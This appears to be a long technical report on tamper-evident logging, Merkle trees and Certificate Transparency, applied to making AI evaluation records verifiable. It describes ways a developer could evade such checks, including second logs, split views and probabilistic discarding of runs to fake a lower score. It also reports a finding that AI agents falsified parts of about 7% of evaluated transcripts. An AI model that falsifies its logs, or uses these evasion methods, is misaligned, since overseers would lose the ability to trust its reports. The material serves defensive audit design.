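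The developer can still change anything it has not yet published. If it publishes the latest hash every midnight and run 4 goes badly at three in the afternoon, it has nine hours to delete the entry and try again. Publishing more often shortens this window and costs only a little more. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for the actions of AI agents, with hashes published on a public blockchain. If an agent takes one action per second, publishing after every 100 actions means that entries can be changed for at most 100 seconds. The estimated cost is $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap secondary network, against $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. An evaluation log with a few entries per run would cost far less.

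The developer should also publish the hash on a fixed schedule, even on days without runs. Otherwise it can hold back the hash until it likes the results. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this delay among the limits of their system, because an outsider has to notice a missed date.

Several organisations can also hold each other's hashes. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 conference paper, Schneier and Kelsey suggested that logging machines regularly exchange their latest hashes and write them into their own logs. If a developer and its testing contractor did this, neither could rewrite its old entries without contradicting the other's log. The developer might still send different hashes to different verifiers. Public logs therefore use witnesses, independent parties that countersign the latest hash after checking that entries have only been added, not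 changed or removed.

Schneier and Kelsey also pointed out that much of this mechanism is unnecessary if the logging machine has a reliable connection to a trusted one, because it can send each entry there as it is written. They were thinking of devices that are often offline, such as electronic wallets, but an evaluation server is usually online and can send just a 32-byte hash of each entry. A live feed of hashes would reveal how often a developer tests its models, which the developer might object to, but it would disclose much less than the results themselves.

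### Replacing and erasing keys

An honest developer also has to worry about intruders, such as a hacker or rogue employee who takes over the logging machine halfway through a series of tests. Signing every entry doesn't help if the intruder steals the signing key, because she can then sign replacements for old entries. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the property needed here, forward integrity, which means that someone who steals today's key can't forge yesterday's entries.

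Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap way to achieve this. The logging machine starts with a secret key A₁, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry i, it takes these steps:

1. It computes the chain hash hᵢ.
2. It uses the key Aᵢ to compute a message authentication code for hᵢ, a short tag that only someone with the key can produce.
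3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ.

Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds A₁₀₁ but can't recover any earlier key. She can delete old entries but can't write replacements with valid tags. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can derive every key and check every tag.

She can also cut the log off after entry 89, and the remaining tags will still be valid. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the machine write a closing entry when a log ends. The intruder can't forge one at position 90 because she doesn't have A₉₀, so the trusted machine receives a log without a valid closing entry. *EmLog* (2017), a paper on a logging system for small devices, describes a later design that combines the signatures on all entries into a single value, so that an intruder can't simply drop the last few. *Rethinking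 Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a fast logging system, and lists cutting off the end of the log first among the attacks Nitro is meant to prevent.

The scheme can't show a verifier that the developer left its own results alone, a limit that matters more for AI evaluation than for the scheme's original uses. The developer owns the logging machine and could copy each key before erasing it. Schneier and Kelsey are clear that nothing protects entries written after a takeover, and a developer who is dishonest from the start is in the same position as an intruder who arrived before entry 1. Replacing keys does let an honest company show that a break-in on Thursday did not alter Wednesday's results.

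Because the key is shared, a verifier who holds A₁ can also forge entries, so the tags would not convince a court or a regulator in a dispute between the verifier and the developer. Some later schemes, such as Logcrypt, use public keys so that anyone can check an entry without being able to create one.

### Opening and closing entries

A developer that logs each run only after it finishes can abandon a bad run without a trace. Writing one entry before the first model call and another after the last makes this harder. The opening entry could contain the run number, the seed, the hashes of the model and tasks, and a reference to the filed plan. The closing entry would add the score, the hash of the transcript and the reason the run ended.

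In the earlier example, a run crashed after 12 of its 20 tasks, with seven successes. The verifier would find an opening entry for that run but no closing entry, and could apply the plan's rule for crashes. Adding an entry after each task would also preserve the seven successes. Five completed runs produce at least ten entries. If runs overlap, run 4 may close after run 5 opens, but the verifier can still match entries to runs because each entry includes its run number.

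The developer has to publish the hash of the opening entry before the first model call. If the hash stays inside the company, an engineer can look at the score, delete the opening and closing entries, and rebuild the chain. Each run should also have a deadline for its closing entry, perhaps 24 hours after the longest run the plan allows, and any run still open after that should count as a breach. Otherwise a developer could claim for months that its worst runs were still in progress.

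Schneier and Kelsey used a similar procedure for whole logs. The logging machine starts a log by sending a message with a deadline to the trusted machine, and writes the reply into the log. If no reply arrives in time, it writes an entry giving the reason and closes the log. An intruder therefore can't delete an entire log and claim that it was never started.

An engineer can still run the tasks without logging them, then write an opening entry only for the repeat. The chain won't reveal the first attempt because she never wrote an entry for it.

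### The delay before an entry is written

Between the end of a run and its closing entry, the result exists only in temporary files or a running program's memory. A crash can erase it, and anyone with access can change it. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured the overhead of shortening this delay for a program that checks requests to an AI system against a policy and logs each decision. The program can answer as soon as it has passed the log entry to the operating system, which may not yet have saved it to disk, or it can wait until the disk confirms the write.

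With four requests at a time, the median was 0.14 milliseconds without waiting and 16 milliseconds with it. Throughput fell from about 27,000 requests per second to 242. Adding workers didn't help because the program writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. With eight workers, the median wait rose to 32 milliseconds.

That is a long delay for a service that answers thousands of people per second. An evaluation run takes minutes or hours, so evaluators have little reason not to wait an extra 16 milliseconds per entry, even if they log every model call.

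Beshane's program also returns a signed receipt that records whether the entry had been written to disk. Anyone who keeps a receipt can later ask the operator to produce the matching entry, so a developer could send its verifier a receipt for each opening entry. Without an outside check, however, the operator can still suppress entries that it has not yet grouped into a signed batch, or restore the whole log from an older copy. An older copy lacks the latest entries, which is the missing-end problem again, and the developer can blame the loss on a failed disk.

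Designers also have to choose what happens when the log stops working. Beshane's program stops accepting requests if it fails to write an entry, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a tool for recording runs of AI agents that drops or summarises events when its storage fills up, because it must never hold up the agent. That is sensible for an agent at work in a business. In an evaluation, completeness matters more than speed, so the run should stop.

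### False entries

If an engineer enters 6 successes for a run that had 11, the chain will preserve the 6 and every link will match. Changing the 6 to 11 later without being noticed will be as hard as changing a correct entry.

An AI agent, as well as an engineer, can falsify a run log. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation non-profit METR carried out with a Redwood Research staff member after a security incident at OpenAI, found that AI agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

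A developer can make false entries harder to produce. If the log includes the hashes of the full transcript and the scoring code, a verifier can score the run again, and an engineer who wants to report six successes has to invent five convincing failures. A short deadline for the closing entry leaves her less time to invent them. The logging software should also run on a machine that the model under test can't reach. A patient forger who controls everything before the entry is written can still get around all of these measures.

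### What three recent tools measured

Agent Flight Recorder, AuditWeave and NovaFabric record AI systems at work. They weren't built for evaluation logs, but they use the same hash chains and signatures. The overheads in the table come from different machines, so they can't be ranked.

| Tool | Cost of logging | Tampering detected in tests | Events never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain logging | Edits and deletions at 9 of 10 positions with the chain alone, and at all 10 with every layer | Completeness is explicitly not a goal |
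| AuditWeave, Nakrani | 22 microseconds per event, against 0.24 for a plain list | 2,000 of 2,000 changes | Assumes honest recording |
| NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Too small to separate from the normal variation between runs | All 3 kinds of change tried | Outside the guarantee |

In Agent Flight Recorder, the chain alone missed changes only at the last position, as expected from the five-run example. A second layer of hashes over each batch of 100 events caught changes there too. The tool detected an alternative log that branched off from the real one only when it had published its own hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that detecting whether an intruder has cut off the end of the log requires a copy on another machine.

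AuditWeave earned its perfect score against simple tampering, in which Nakrani changed, reordered, deleted or inserted an event and left the rest of the chain as it was. The trials probably never removed the last event, because that deletion breaks no link and would have gone undetected. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain, and leaves publishing the latest hash to future work.

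The most useful results for a verifier are the faults found in NovaFabric. An early version attached itself to the wrong network port and recorded no model calls. Another recorded model calls but lost every network call, file change and human approval without an error message. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found these gaps by listing in advance the kinds of event each test scenario should produce and comparing the list with the record. After the repairs, the records contained on average only 65% of the expected kinds, partly because the tool can't yet capture some of them.

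NovaFabric also recorded every expected model call and every expected call to one type of tool, 560 in all. According to the paper, however, NovaFabric counted these from its own records, so a call missing from both those records and the list of expected events would not have lowered the score.

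## Merkle-tree transparency logs and a single shared record

To check one run in a hash chain, a verifier has to recompute every later link up to the last published hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that this could take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events. Their design arranges the hashes in a tree, which reduces this to about 3 KB. It also gives a short proof that a log has only grown since an earlier date. Public logs of website certificates use nearly the same tree, and a decade of mistakes by their operators is the best evidence of how such logs fail.

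### Building a tree over eight runs

The structure is a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental internet specification with the number RFC 9162, give exact rules for building one. Suppose a developer has logged eight runs, with entries e₁ to e₈. Each entry becomes a leaf of the tree:

Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ eᵢ)

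Here 0x00 is a single byte with the value zero. Neighbouring hashes then combine in pairs, this time behind a byte with the value one:

N₁₋₂ = H(0x01 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)

The same rule gives N₃₋₄, N₅₋₆ and N₇₋₈, then N₁₋₄ and N₅₋₈, and finally a single hash at the top, the root R₈.

```
                    R₈
             /              \
         N₁₋₄                N₅₋₈
        /    \              /    \
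    N₁₋₂      N₃₋₄      N₅₋₆      N₇₋₈
    /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
  L₁    L₂  L₃    L₄  L₅    L₆  L₇    L₈
```

The two prefixes distinguish leaf hashes from inner-node hashes. Without them, a developer could claim that the 64 bytes of L₁ ‖ L₂ were a single log entry, because its leaf hash would be N₁₋₂. The same root would then match both a log of eight runs and a log of four meaningless entries.

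The number of entries doesn't have to be a power of two. With six entries, the left subtree holds the first four, the largest power of two below six, and the right subtree holds the other two, so R₆ = H(0x01 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₆). The number of entries alone determines the shape of the tree.

### Proving that a run is in the log

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry belongs to the tree with a particular root. Suppose the verifier already has R₈ and knows that the log has eight entries. The developer hands over e₃, a run with 11 successes, together with three hashes: L₄, N₁₋₂ and N₅₋₈. The verifier then works up the tree:

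1. L₃ = H(0x00 ‖ e₃)
2. N₃₋₄ = H(0x01 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)
3. N₁₋₄ = H(0x01 ‖ N₁₋₂ ‖ N₃₋₄)
4. R = H(0x01 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₈)

If R equals R₈, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the developer presented it. If the developer had changed the 11 to a 6, L₃ would be different, and so would every hash above it. To reach R₈ anyway, the developer would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The verifier learns nothing about the scores of the other seven runs, as long as the entries are hard to guess.

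An inclusion proof contains one 32-byte hash for each level of the tree. A log of a million runs needs 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so each proof is 640 bytes. Doubling the number of runs adds 32 bytes to the proof.

### Proving that the log has only grown

Suppose the verifier received R₆ on Monday, when the log had six entries, and R₈ on Friday. A consistency proof shows that Friday's log begins with the same six entries. The developer sends N₅₋₆, N₇₋₈ and N₁₋₄, and the verifier takes these steps:

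1. Compute H(0x01 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₆) and compare it with Monday's R₆.
2. Compute N₅₋₈ = H(0x01 ‖ N₅₋₆ ‖ N₇₋₈).
3. Compute H(0x01 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₈) and compare it with Friday's R₈.

Steps 1 and 3 use the same N₁₋₄ and N₅₋₆, which together fix the first six entries. If the developer had lowered the score of run 3 on Wednesday, Friday's tree would contain a different N₁₋₄, and no single value of N₁₋₄ could match both roots. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

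These proofs only help if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log keeper who knows that nobody will check a new entry or root can tamper with it freely. They require at least one auditor to check each root, though not every auditor has to check them all.

### How Certificate Transparency works

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a certain key belongs to that site. In 2011, hackers broke into one such authority, DigiNotar. According to *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025), that attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs.

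A certificate authority sends each new certificate, or a preview of it, to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The operator then adds the entry, computes the new root and signs a log head containing the time, the number of entries and the root. The receipts come with the certificate, and the major browsers refuse certificates without them.

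The specification requires operators to sign a new log head at regular intervals even when nothing has changed. It also limits how often they may sign, because an operator who made a new head for every visitor could use the heads to track them. Since a head may be up to one delay old, a bad certificate can circulate for up to twice the delay before outsiders can find it in the log.

Outside monitors and auditors check the logs. Monitors download every new entry, recompute the root, and look for certificates that concern them, such as certificates for a bank's address that the bank never requested. Auditors check that each receipt has led to an entry and that each new head extends the older ones. An auditor who finds that a promised entry is missing usually has signed proof, because the operator signed both the receipt and the log head that omits the entry.

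### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can pass all of these checks by keeping two versions of the log, which is called a split view. It could show an auditor in London all eight runs, and an auditor in Washington a version in which a harmless run replaces run 3. The operator only appends to each version, so it can give each auditor valid consistency proofs. Neither auditor would notice, because a consistency proof only compares two heads that the auditor has seen. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent this, and conclude that its users have to trust each log.

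The two auditors would discover the fraud by comparing heads. Two heads signed by the same operator, with the same number of entries but different roots, prove misconduct. Exchanging heads is called gossip, and the specification does not define how to do it. Crosby and Wallach propose that either everyone who adds an entry immediately passes the resulting head to auditors, or the operator publishes its heads where all auditors see the same ones. Gossip detects a split view only after it has happened, and only if people who were shown different versions of the log compare heads.

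Witnesses prevent most split views in advance. The operator sends each new head to several independent witnesses with a consistency proof from the previous head. Each witness stores the last head it signed for that log, checks the proof, and countersigns the new head. The verifier rejects any head without enough countersignatures.

If a verifier requires countersignatures from k of n witnesses, two conflicting heads need 2k countersignatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and three required countersignatures, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. If four were required, the operator would need three dishonest witnesses, but the log would stop whenever two witnesses were offline.

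For evaluation logs, the witnesses could be government institutes, audit firms and rival developers, who have little reason to help a competitor cheat. However, witnesses check only that the log has grown without changes to earlier entries, so they would not notice a run that the developer never entered.

### How certificate logs have failed

Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitor Cert Spotter, counted 23 certificate log failures between 2016 and 2025 and classed 16 of them as fatal (*Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, 2025).

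| Failure | Cases | Fatal | What it would mean for an evaluation log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt issued but entry never added | 6 | 6 | A logged run disappears from the record |
| Entry added too late | 5 | 0 | A verifier can't yet see a run that has taken place |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 | Testing stops, or continues unlogged |
| Conflicting log heads | 4 | 4 | Verifiers may hold different records |
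| Lost data | 1 | 1 | Nobody can check the affected entries |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 | The run's entry contradicts itself or the log |
| Signing key compromised | 1 | 1 | An intruder can sign false heads and receipts |

Ayer traces most of the failures to unsuitable databases and to software that issues receipts before storing the entries. He attributes two to cosmic rays and one to a break-in, and lists the causes of four as unknown. None of the failures with a known cause came from an operator trying to hide an entry. The checks are good at catching accidents, but they have hardly been tested against deliberate cheating.

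Ordinary breakdowns have caused logs to issue conflicting heads. The mailing-list thread *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017) traces one case to an outage at the storage service that Venafi's log depended on. In December 2017, StartCom's log failed to add certificates for which it had issued receipts. A participant in *StartCom Log misbehaving* (2017) wrote that, unlike uptime problems, this failure could not be disputed because it came with "cryptographic evidence". In May 2020, the certificate authority DigiCert shut down one of its logs after finding that flaws in its server-management software might have exposed the signing key (DigiCert, 2020).

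On 30 June 2021, a single wrong bit broke DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. Ayer recounts in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) that his monitor downloaded 65,569,149 entries from the log and computed a root that didn't match the signed head. He traced the mismatch to one entry, computed its correct hash, and flipped one bit at a time until he reached the hash in the tree. One of the hash's 256 bits had changed before the operator signed the head, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. O'Brien explained in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (2021) that nobody could repair the log, since that would mean finding a certificate to fit the wrong hash. Chrome stopped counting new receipts from the log three weeks later.

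Several logs failed in 2025 because of heavy load or database problems. Chrome dropped two DigiCert logs in April because certificates with valid receipts were still missing from them (DeBlasio, *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*, 2025). A database for a third log, Nessie 2025, became overloaded on 27 March, and Blevins recommended retiring the log because entries appeared to be missing (*DigiCert working to address log issues*, 2025). A fourth, Yeti 2025, followed in July after what Ibarra Lopez called unrecoverable errors (*Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, 2025). That same month, Ayer found that parts of a new Cloudflare log were missing, and Cloudflare withdrew its request for Chrome to accept the log (Valenta, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, 2025).

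These failures did not break websites. Browsers require receipts from at least two logs, so a certificate still works if one log fails. A developer could likewise send each evaluation entry to two logs with different operators.

Ayer recommends that operators issue a receipt only after signing and storing a tree head that covers the entry, keep the data in simple files rather than a database, and use software that tolerates configuration mistakes. He estimates that these steps would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. An evaluation log can easily follow the first recommendation, because a run can wait a few seconds for its receipt.

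Receipts also establish who is to blame for a missing entry. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, 2026) describes a log whose timestamps implied that the operator had added some entries too late. The operator replied that it had never returned receipts for them, and Chrome's policy requires operators to add a certificate only if they have issued a receipt for it. If an outside operator runs an evaluation log, a developer without a receipt can't show that it submitted an entry. The test plan should therefore forbid starting a run before the receipt for its opening entry arrives.

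Someone also has to keep checking the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes how Google's own software tests logs almost continuously for availability, inclusion and consistency, and how security engineers take turns handling the alerts. Without a similar team, nobody would request the proofs that an evaluation log offers.

### Monitors that missed entries

Tools for searching a log, such as Certificate Transparency monitors, can miss entries even when the log is complete. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments that asked popular monitors for all the certificates of 6,000 randomly chosen domains. No monitor returned a complete list for every domain, and the results omitted between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates.

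Sun and colleagues then built software that sends the same queries to several monitors and compares the answers. In a 52-day trial in early 2020, it found 14 potential faults in six monitors. One monitor's search was case-sensitive, so a fraudulent certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for "www.facebook.com". The researchers reported the faults to the vendors, who may have fixed some of them since.

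Most website owners depend on such services because the logs grew by around 15 million records a day in 2022. An evaluation log would grow by perhaps a few hundred entries a day, so a verifier can download all of it. The verifier should do this because a search for "cyber" might miss a run that an engineer labelled "Cyber" or "CTF".

### Using the entry count to find withheld runs

Suppose the developer's log has 1,000 entries when the 200 runs of the hacking tasks planned earlier begin. Each run adds an opening and a closing entry, and none needs a retry, so the final log head shows 1,400 entries. The verifier asks for entries 1,001 to 1,400, hashes them, and checks that they lead to the signed root. If the developer withholds the closing entry of run 137, the verifier has 399 entries for 400 places and can see which one is missing. The developer can't remove the entry and renumber the rest,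 because witnesses have already countersigned heads that include it.

A hash chain with a published count would reveal the same gap. The tree helps when verifiers have different access rights. A regulator could examine all 400 entries, while an insurer allowed to see only one run could check it against the same log head with a proof of a few hundred bytes.

The log may also contain other tests that the verifier has no right to open. The developer could label each entry with its test type in plain text, but it might label a bad hacking run as a chemistry run. An independent auditor could check for this by opening a random sample of the other entries. If five of 2,000 other entries are mislabelled hacking runs, a sample of 200 has only about a 41% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Five hidden runs are enough to matter, so the auditor would do better to open every entry.

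A bank can recognise a certificate it didn't request in a certificate log because it knows which ones it did request. This advantage is hard to reproduce in AI evaluation logs. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a tamper-evident log for funding agencies that use AI to score proposals. Each evaluation would produce a signed record containing the output and hashes of the proposal, model and scoring rules. Applicants would at least know that a record of their own proposal should exist, whereas no outsider is waiting for the result of a particular run in a developer's internal safety test.

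### When the data behind a hash is gone

The log needs only a hash of each run's transcript, and the transcript usually stays on the developer's servers. If somebody deletes the transcript, the hash proves that it existed and would identify a surviving copy, but nobody can reconstruct the transcript from the hash. The developer may blame a failed disk, and the Yeti 2022 log shows that data can stop matching its hash without anyone being at fault. A test plan can treat a missing transcript like a second crash and count the run as a breach.

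Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest log keeper from destroying records in its own custody, and leave the problem to replication. A copy proved useful when some entries in Let's Encrypt's Oak 2022 certificate log had the wrong timestamps after a database migration in December 2021. The incident report, *Oak 2022*, could include an entry's original timestamp because Google kept a mirror of the log.

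A developer could deposit an encrypted copy of each transcript with an outside party at the time of the closing entry. If the developer alone held the key, it could conceal a transcript by claiming to have lost the key, so several trustees should each hold part of the key.

It can be legitimate to delete some records, such as old pilot runs or transcripts with dangerous technical details. Crosby and Wallach extend their tree so that each entry has attributes, such as type and date, which also feed into the hashes above it. A log keeper can then delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it has deleted no others. A developer could use this to discard pilot runs after two years without casting doubt on the official runs.

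### What a confidential log still reveals

Evaluation logs can be public without exposing results if each entry is a salted hash whose contents the developer reveals only to the verifier. However, the number of entries and their times remain visible. If a developer's log of hacking tests gains 400 entries in a week after months with few, a rival can guess that a new model is nearly ready. Certificate logs leak information similarly, because anyone can search them for the addresses of sites that a company hasn't announced.

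The developer can hide its activity by adding an entry every five minutes. When there is nothing to log, it adds a salted hash of the word "empty". Outsiders see 288 entries a day regardless of what the developer does. The verifier opens all of them and discards the empty ones. A run may have to wait up to five minutes to start. Over March and April the verifier would open 17,568 entries, which software can do in seconds.

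### Existing logs and software

Developers could do all of this with existing tools. Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, runs Rekor, a log that the PRML registry can use for test plans. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers of AI models sign them and record the signatures in Rekor, so that everyone who downloads a model can check that they have the same version. An evaluation plan could then identify the model under test by citing its Rekor entry.

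Rekor is less suited to counting runs. Many organisations write to it, so the total in its log head doesn't show how many entries one developer has made. A verifier would have to filter entries by the signer's identity, and a developer could sign its bad runs under a different identity.

Meiklejohn and colleagues compared Rekor with two other logging projects in May 2025. Sigsum requires users to manage their own keys. SCITT, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, is designing a general framework for recording signed statements about software. A signed statement that an evaluation run took place would fit this framework well, but Meiklejohn and colleagues described SCITT as being at an early stage and not suitable for production. They also noted low adoption of an earlier signing feature on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which publishers had used for fewer than 2% of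 its models.

The largest technical change is the move to tiled logs, which Filippo Valsorda suggested in 2023. An older log's server computes each proof on request. The operator of a tiled log stores the tree as small fixed files, called tiles, and the user downloads the relevant ones and assembles the proof. Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit certificate authority, reports that such logs cost much less to run and are more reliable. Tiled logs also eliminate the delay between receipt and inclusion, as Ayer recommends. Chrome at first required every certificate to have at least one receipt from an older type of log, as a precaution against faults in the new software. By November 2025 it was considering dropping that rule, according to *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025), a post to the certificate log mailing list. Sigstore also released a tiled version of Rekor in 2025.

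Operators of certificate logs don't keep them for long, because expired certificates are of little interest. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced in January that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs for 2025 and keep the tiled ones online until at least the end of February. A regulator investigating an AI accident may need evaluation records from years earlier, so the operator of an evaluation log would have to commit to keeping it for much longer.

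### A second log

Nothing described so far stops a developer from keeping two logs. Suppose it starts logs A and B, each with its own signing key. It records every run in B, looks at the scores, and copies the good runs into A with new timestamps. The verifier is told only about A. Public random numbers would prevent the copying, but the developer could still use B for practice runs.

In a split view, an operator signs two contradictory versions of the same log. Logs A and B instead have different keys and don't contradict each other, so comparing their heads reveals no conflict, and witnesses can honestly countersign both.

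The obvious countermeasure is to recognise only one log per developer. The developer would have to name that log in a public register before testing starts, along with its key and first log head. Browser makers similarly keep lists of the certificate logs they accept. Someone has to keep such a list current, and its users have to follow the changes. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* reports that other applications copied Chrome's list without permission and broke, sometimes severely, when Google updated it.

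A register would stop the developer from presenting log B to another customer as its official record, but not from keeping B privately. A verifier can't distinguish a run recorded only in B from a run that nobody recorded, because in both cases log A has no gaps, its entry count is correct, and every proof succeeds.

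## Why an append-only log cannot show that every run was logged

Log A passes every check because each check only compares the log with an earlier version of itself or with entries that somebody submitted. In the formal model in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a monitor can show that a log isn't append-only by pointing to an entry that was once visible and no longer is. A run that nobody logged was never visible, so the monitor has no such entry to point to.

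A consistency proof between Monday's log and Friday's log establishes that Friday's log contains every run in Monday's. A complete record must contain every run within the stated scope that the developer has performed by Friday. Consistency proofs don't establish this, however many pairs of dates the verifier compares. If the developer logs 200 runs of the hacking tasks and an engineer makes one more on her own machine without logging it, the log contains only 200 of the 201 runs, but every consistency proof is still valid.

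### Two histories with the same evidence

A better log design would not remove this limit, because it follows from two premises about the evidence:

1. Everything the verifier sees comes from the developer.
2. Leaving a run out of the log changes nothing else that the developer hands over.

In one possible history, the developer made 200 runs and logged them all. In another, it made the same 200 runs and also the engineer's run, which it left out of the log. Under these premises, the verifier receives the same entries, signatures and countersigned log heads in both histories, so any procedure for checking them gives the same verdict. A verdict of "complete" would be wrong in the second history. A verifier who wants never to be wrong has to answer that they can't tell.

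*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a version of this for AI agents working for a firm, such as one that sends emails. In the model, the firm may omit actions from its own records but never invents any, and records kept by independent parties are accurate. A rule for judging a claim returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. Suppose that in every possible history the agent could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records. Then no sound rule can return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders make no difference, because omitting an action leaves them all unchanged. The proof doesn't depend on what the actions are, so it also applies to evaluation runs.

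The proof is about certainty, and a verifier may be content with probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the developer hid a run change by a factor:

(odds after reading the log) = (odds before) × (chance of this log if the developer hid runs) / (chance of this log if it hid none)

If both kinds of developer are equally likely to produce the log, the factor is 1. A verifier who thought there was a 20% chance of hidden runs before reading the log should still put the chance at 20% afterwards. To change that estimate, the verifier needs evidence from someone else, or a log whose contents are more likely if runs are missing.

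### Records that somebody else writes

The developer is not the only source of evidence when a run leaves a record with another party. In Zhao's worked example, which uses invented records, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four such emails from the same account. Zhao also cites a 2026 preprint that tested this by planting 28 omissions and false entries in agent logs. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

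An outside test site can serve as the gateway in AI evaluation. If the site keeps its tasks secret and scores the answers on its own computers, its operator can count how many times each developer has submitted a model. Chatbot Arena had this information about Meta's private variants. But the operator can only count runs submitted to the site. The developer can save the tasks from its first submission and repeat them in private, or write similar tasks of its own. A firm can force all its email through one gateway, but a developer that holds the model's weights can run the model on any machine with enough memory.

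Asking the other party for signed receipts doesn't solve this either. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the recipient of an AI agent's action sign a receipt for it, but distinguishes verifying each receipt from knowing that the set is complete. Its remedies include downloading the whole log and sending each receipt to several independent logs. Both help if a log operator withholds a receipt, but not if nobody wrote one.

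A verifier can notice that a record is missing only if a rule requires it to exist. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) makes this point about several logging standards. RFC 5848, a standard for signing system log messages, can reveal that a message was lost in transit, but it doesn't specify which events must generate a message. A transparency log has the same limit unless its users add rules about what to submit. A filed test plan can serve as such a rule, but only for the runs it lists.

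The engineer who made an unlogged run could tell a regulator, but silence from staff is only weak evidence that every run was logged. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about the run has a 5% chance of speaking up. If only one person knows, the verifier has a 95% chance of hearing nothing. If ten people know and decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks rises to 40%. Colleagues on the same team rarely decide independently, but a company would still find it harder to hide a large testing programme than one afternoon's work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff interviews and to records of how a company allocates its computing power, which would let an auditor compare what engineers remember with the log.

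### Failures missing from the scores

Hiding bad runs can leave a trace in the runs that remain. In the earlier example, the developer of the 40% model has no fixed plan, makes 200 runs and presents only the 83 that stayed under the limit. These runs average 5.9 successes, which suggests a success rate of about 30%. But a model with that rate would reach eight or more successes in roughly 22% of its runs, or about 18 times in 83, and the log contains no such run. If the tasks are independent, the chance of this happening without hidden runs is less than one in a hundred million.

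A verifier should be very suspicious of this log, since the Bayes factor would be enormous. In practice the test is less powerful. Real models' scores vary less than this calculation assumes, so an honest log may also have no high scores.

A developer who knows some statistics can also avoid leaving this trace. Instead of discarding every run above the limit, it keeps a run with k successes with probability 0.808ᵏ. It always keeps a run with no successes, and keeps 43% of runs with four, 18% of runs with eight and 10% of runs with eleven. For a 40% model, the chance of k successes is proportional to C(20, k) · (0.4/0.6)ᵏ. Multiplying by 0.808ᵏ gives

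C(20, k) · (0.538)ᵏ

and 0.538 is 0.35/0.65, so the logged scores have precisely the distribution of a model with a 35% success rate. The log includes some runs above the limit, as it should, and the average is about seven. Every entry is a genuine run. No statistical test of the scores can distinguish this log from an honest one.

The developer needs about 1,000 runs to fill a log with 200 in this way. Taking seeds from public randomness would prevent this for planned runs, but not for runs outside the plan. The other 800 runs still use computing time, so independent counts of computation are a more promising way to detect them than the scores.

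### Why nearly all web certificates are in the logs

Certificate Transparency has the same limit, since a certificate authority can issue a certificate without submitting it to any log. Yet the logs contain nearly all the certificates that public websites use, because browsers refuse any certificate that comes without receipts from approved logs. Chrome has applied this rule to all new publicly trusted certificates since April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018, and Firefox on desktop in early 2025.

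The rule makes secrecy useless to an attacker. If a criminal obtains a false certificate for a bank's website and keeps it out of the logs, customers' browsers will show a warning instead of the fake site. If he logs the certificate to get receipts, the bank can find it.

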